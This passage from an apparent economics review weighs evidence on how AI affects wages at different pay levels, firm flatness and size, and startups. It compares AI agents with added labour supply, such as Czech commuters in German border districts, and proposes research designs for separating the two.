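Only one study reports effects at different pay levels. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude. In occupations with heavy AI use, they found that real wage growth fell 6.7% after 2023, with no effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% in the bottom quarter of the pay scale and 24.3% for service jobs, but they found no significant effect for the highest earners.

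If these estimates are right, they contradict the prediction that workers at the bottom of the pay scale gain from advanced AI. They fit the prediction that those workers lose from basic AI, but not that workers at the top gain from it. The estimates deserve caution, partly because Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm. They also find that AI lowers pay but not employment, while the payroll data show the reverse, and their figure for service jobs probably rests on a few occupations. No study yet gives good evidence of gains at both ends of the pay scale or rules them out.

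### Are firms becoming flatter or smaller?

Two studies cited by Farach find that firms become flatter when they adopt AI. In a study of more than 3,100 American public companies, Ewens and Giroud (2025) found that firms cut layers of management after adopting AI. Babina and co-authors (2023) found that firms investing in AI became flatter, with a smaller share of mid-level and senior staff.

The first result supports Farach's own prediction that AI widens managers' spans of control and so removes layers. It cannot test Ide and Talamàs's model, which allows only two layers. The second result, fewer senior staff, means fewer solvers in that model, which fits its prediction for advanced AI and contradicts its prediction for basic AI.

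This result is also the opposite of Hosseini and Lichtinger's, in which juniors become scarcer. The two studies probably concern different technologies. The research by Babina and co-authors appeared in 2023, so it mainly describes forecasting and classification software, not AI that writes reports or code. Forecasting software may have taken over some of the judgements that managers used to make, while generative AI took over the drafts that juniors used to write.

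Cause and effect are hard to separate here as well. A company that wants to cut costs may remove managers and buy AI in the same year. Flat firms may also already be better at using AI. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) tests a version of this idea, that firms learn more from AI specialists hired from flatter companies. It measures flatness by sorting job titles into twelve levels. This method counts ranks, not the number of people or agents each manager supervises, about which the theories make their clearest predictions.

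Evidence on how AI affects firm size is mixed. In theory, basic AI should make firms smaller, but Hosseini and Lichtinger report that Babina and co-authors (2024) found faster growth in both sales and employment at American firms that invested in AI in the 2010s. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that, among large technology companies, those with more advanced AI have more employees. But larger firms can more easily afford to adopt AI, so this finding does not show that AI made them large.

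New firms may offer better evidence, because they can organise around AI from the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two 2026 studies which suggest that startups built around AI have smaller, more technical and more senior workforces. This is the closest match to the prediction for basic AI, where a firm consists of one solver and a few agents. Imas and colleagues likewise describe a labour market today with leaner startups, flatter organisations and steady or rising demand for experienced managers.

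Startups backed by investors, however, are a tiny share of new businesses. Applications to start a business in the United States are well above their pre-pandemic level, but this is weak evidence that more people can now run a firm with agents instead of employees. The increase began in 2020, before such agents existed, and many applications never lead to a working business.

### Telling AI apart from a rise in labour supply

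In the payroll data, junior employment in jobs exposed to AI fell while pay barely changed. A rise in the number of young people looking for office jobs cannot explain this pattern, because it would have raised junior employment and lowered pay.

The idea that AI agents act like extra workers missing from the payroll is much harder to reject. When Czech commuters worked in German border districts in the 1990s, firms hired fewer local people, but few locals lost their jobs and their wages fell only a little. If German records had left out the commuters, they would have looked much like today's American data on junior workers. Slower hiring with stable pay is therefore not evidence that AI differs from added labour.

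To make the comparison properly, researchers would need to measure the work agents do in each firm in units of one person's working time. They could then compare how many people that work displaces with the figure for the Czech commuters. Counting agents or measuring AI spending would not be enough, because the same task needs less compute every year.

Pay is another test, and the table shows how wages change at four levels of knowledge in the worked example. The last column shows the earlier case, in which unskilled newcomers number a tenth of the population.

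| Person's knowledge | Basic AI (0.425) | Advanced AI (0.85) | Unskilled newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| 0.425 | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.85 | +0.47 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| 1 | +0.42 | +0.42 | +0.02 |

Whether the newcomers are human or AI, the people who know as much as they do lose the most. But one AI model can replace another within months, while the skills of a human population change over decades. If AI's knowledge rises from 0.425 to 0.85, the largest loss moves to people with knowledge 0.85, and someone with knowledge 0.425 goes from losing to gaining. Immigration or a larger generation of graduates would not normally produce such a rapid shift. To look for it, researchers would have to give people and successive AI models the same problems from real jobs, then track pay at each level of skill.

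Measuring effects on non-users requires a different design. Researchers could offer agents to most firms in some local labour markets and to only a few in others, then compare the firms without agents across the two kinds of market. If AI affects non-users, these firms' productivity, hiring and pay should differ. This design would miss effects that spread across the whole country, such as a change in the price of compute, but it would capture much of what a comparison between users and non-users leaves out.
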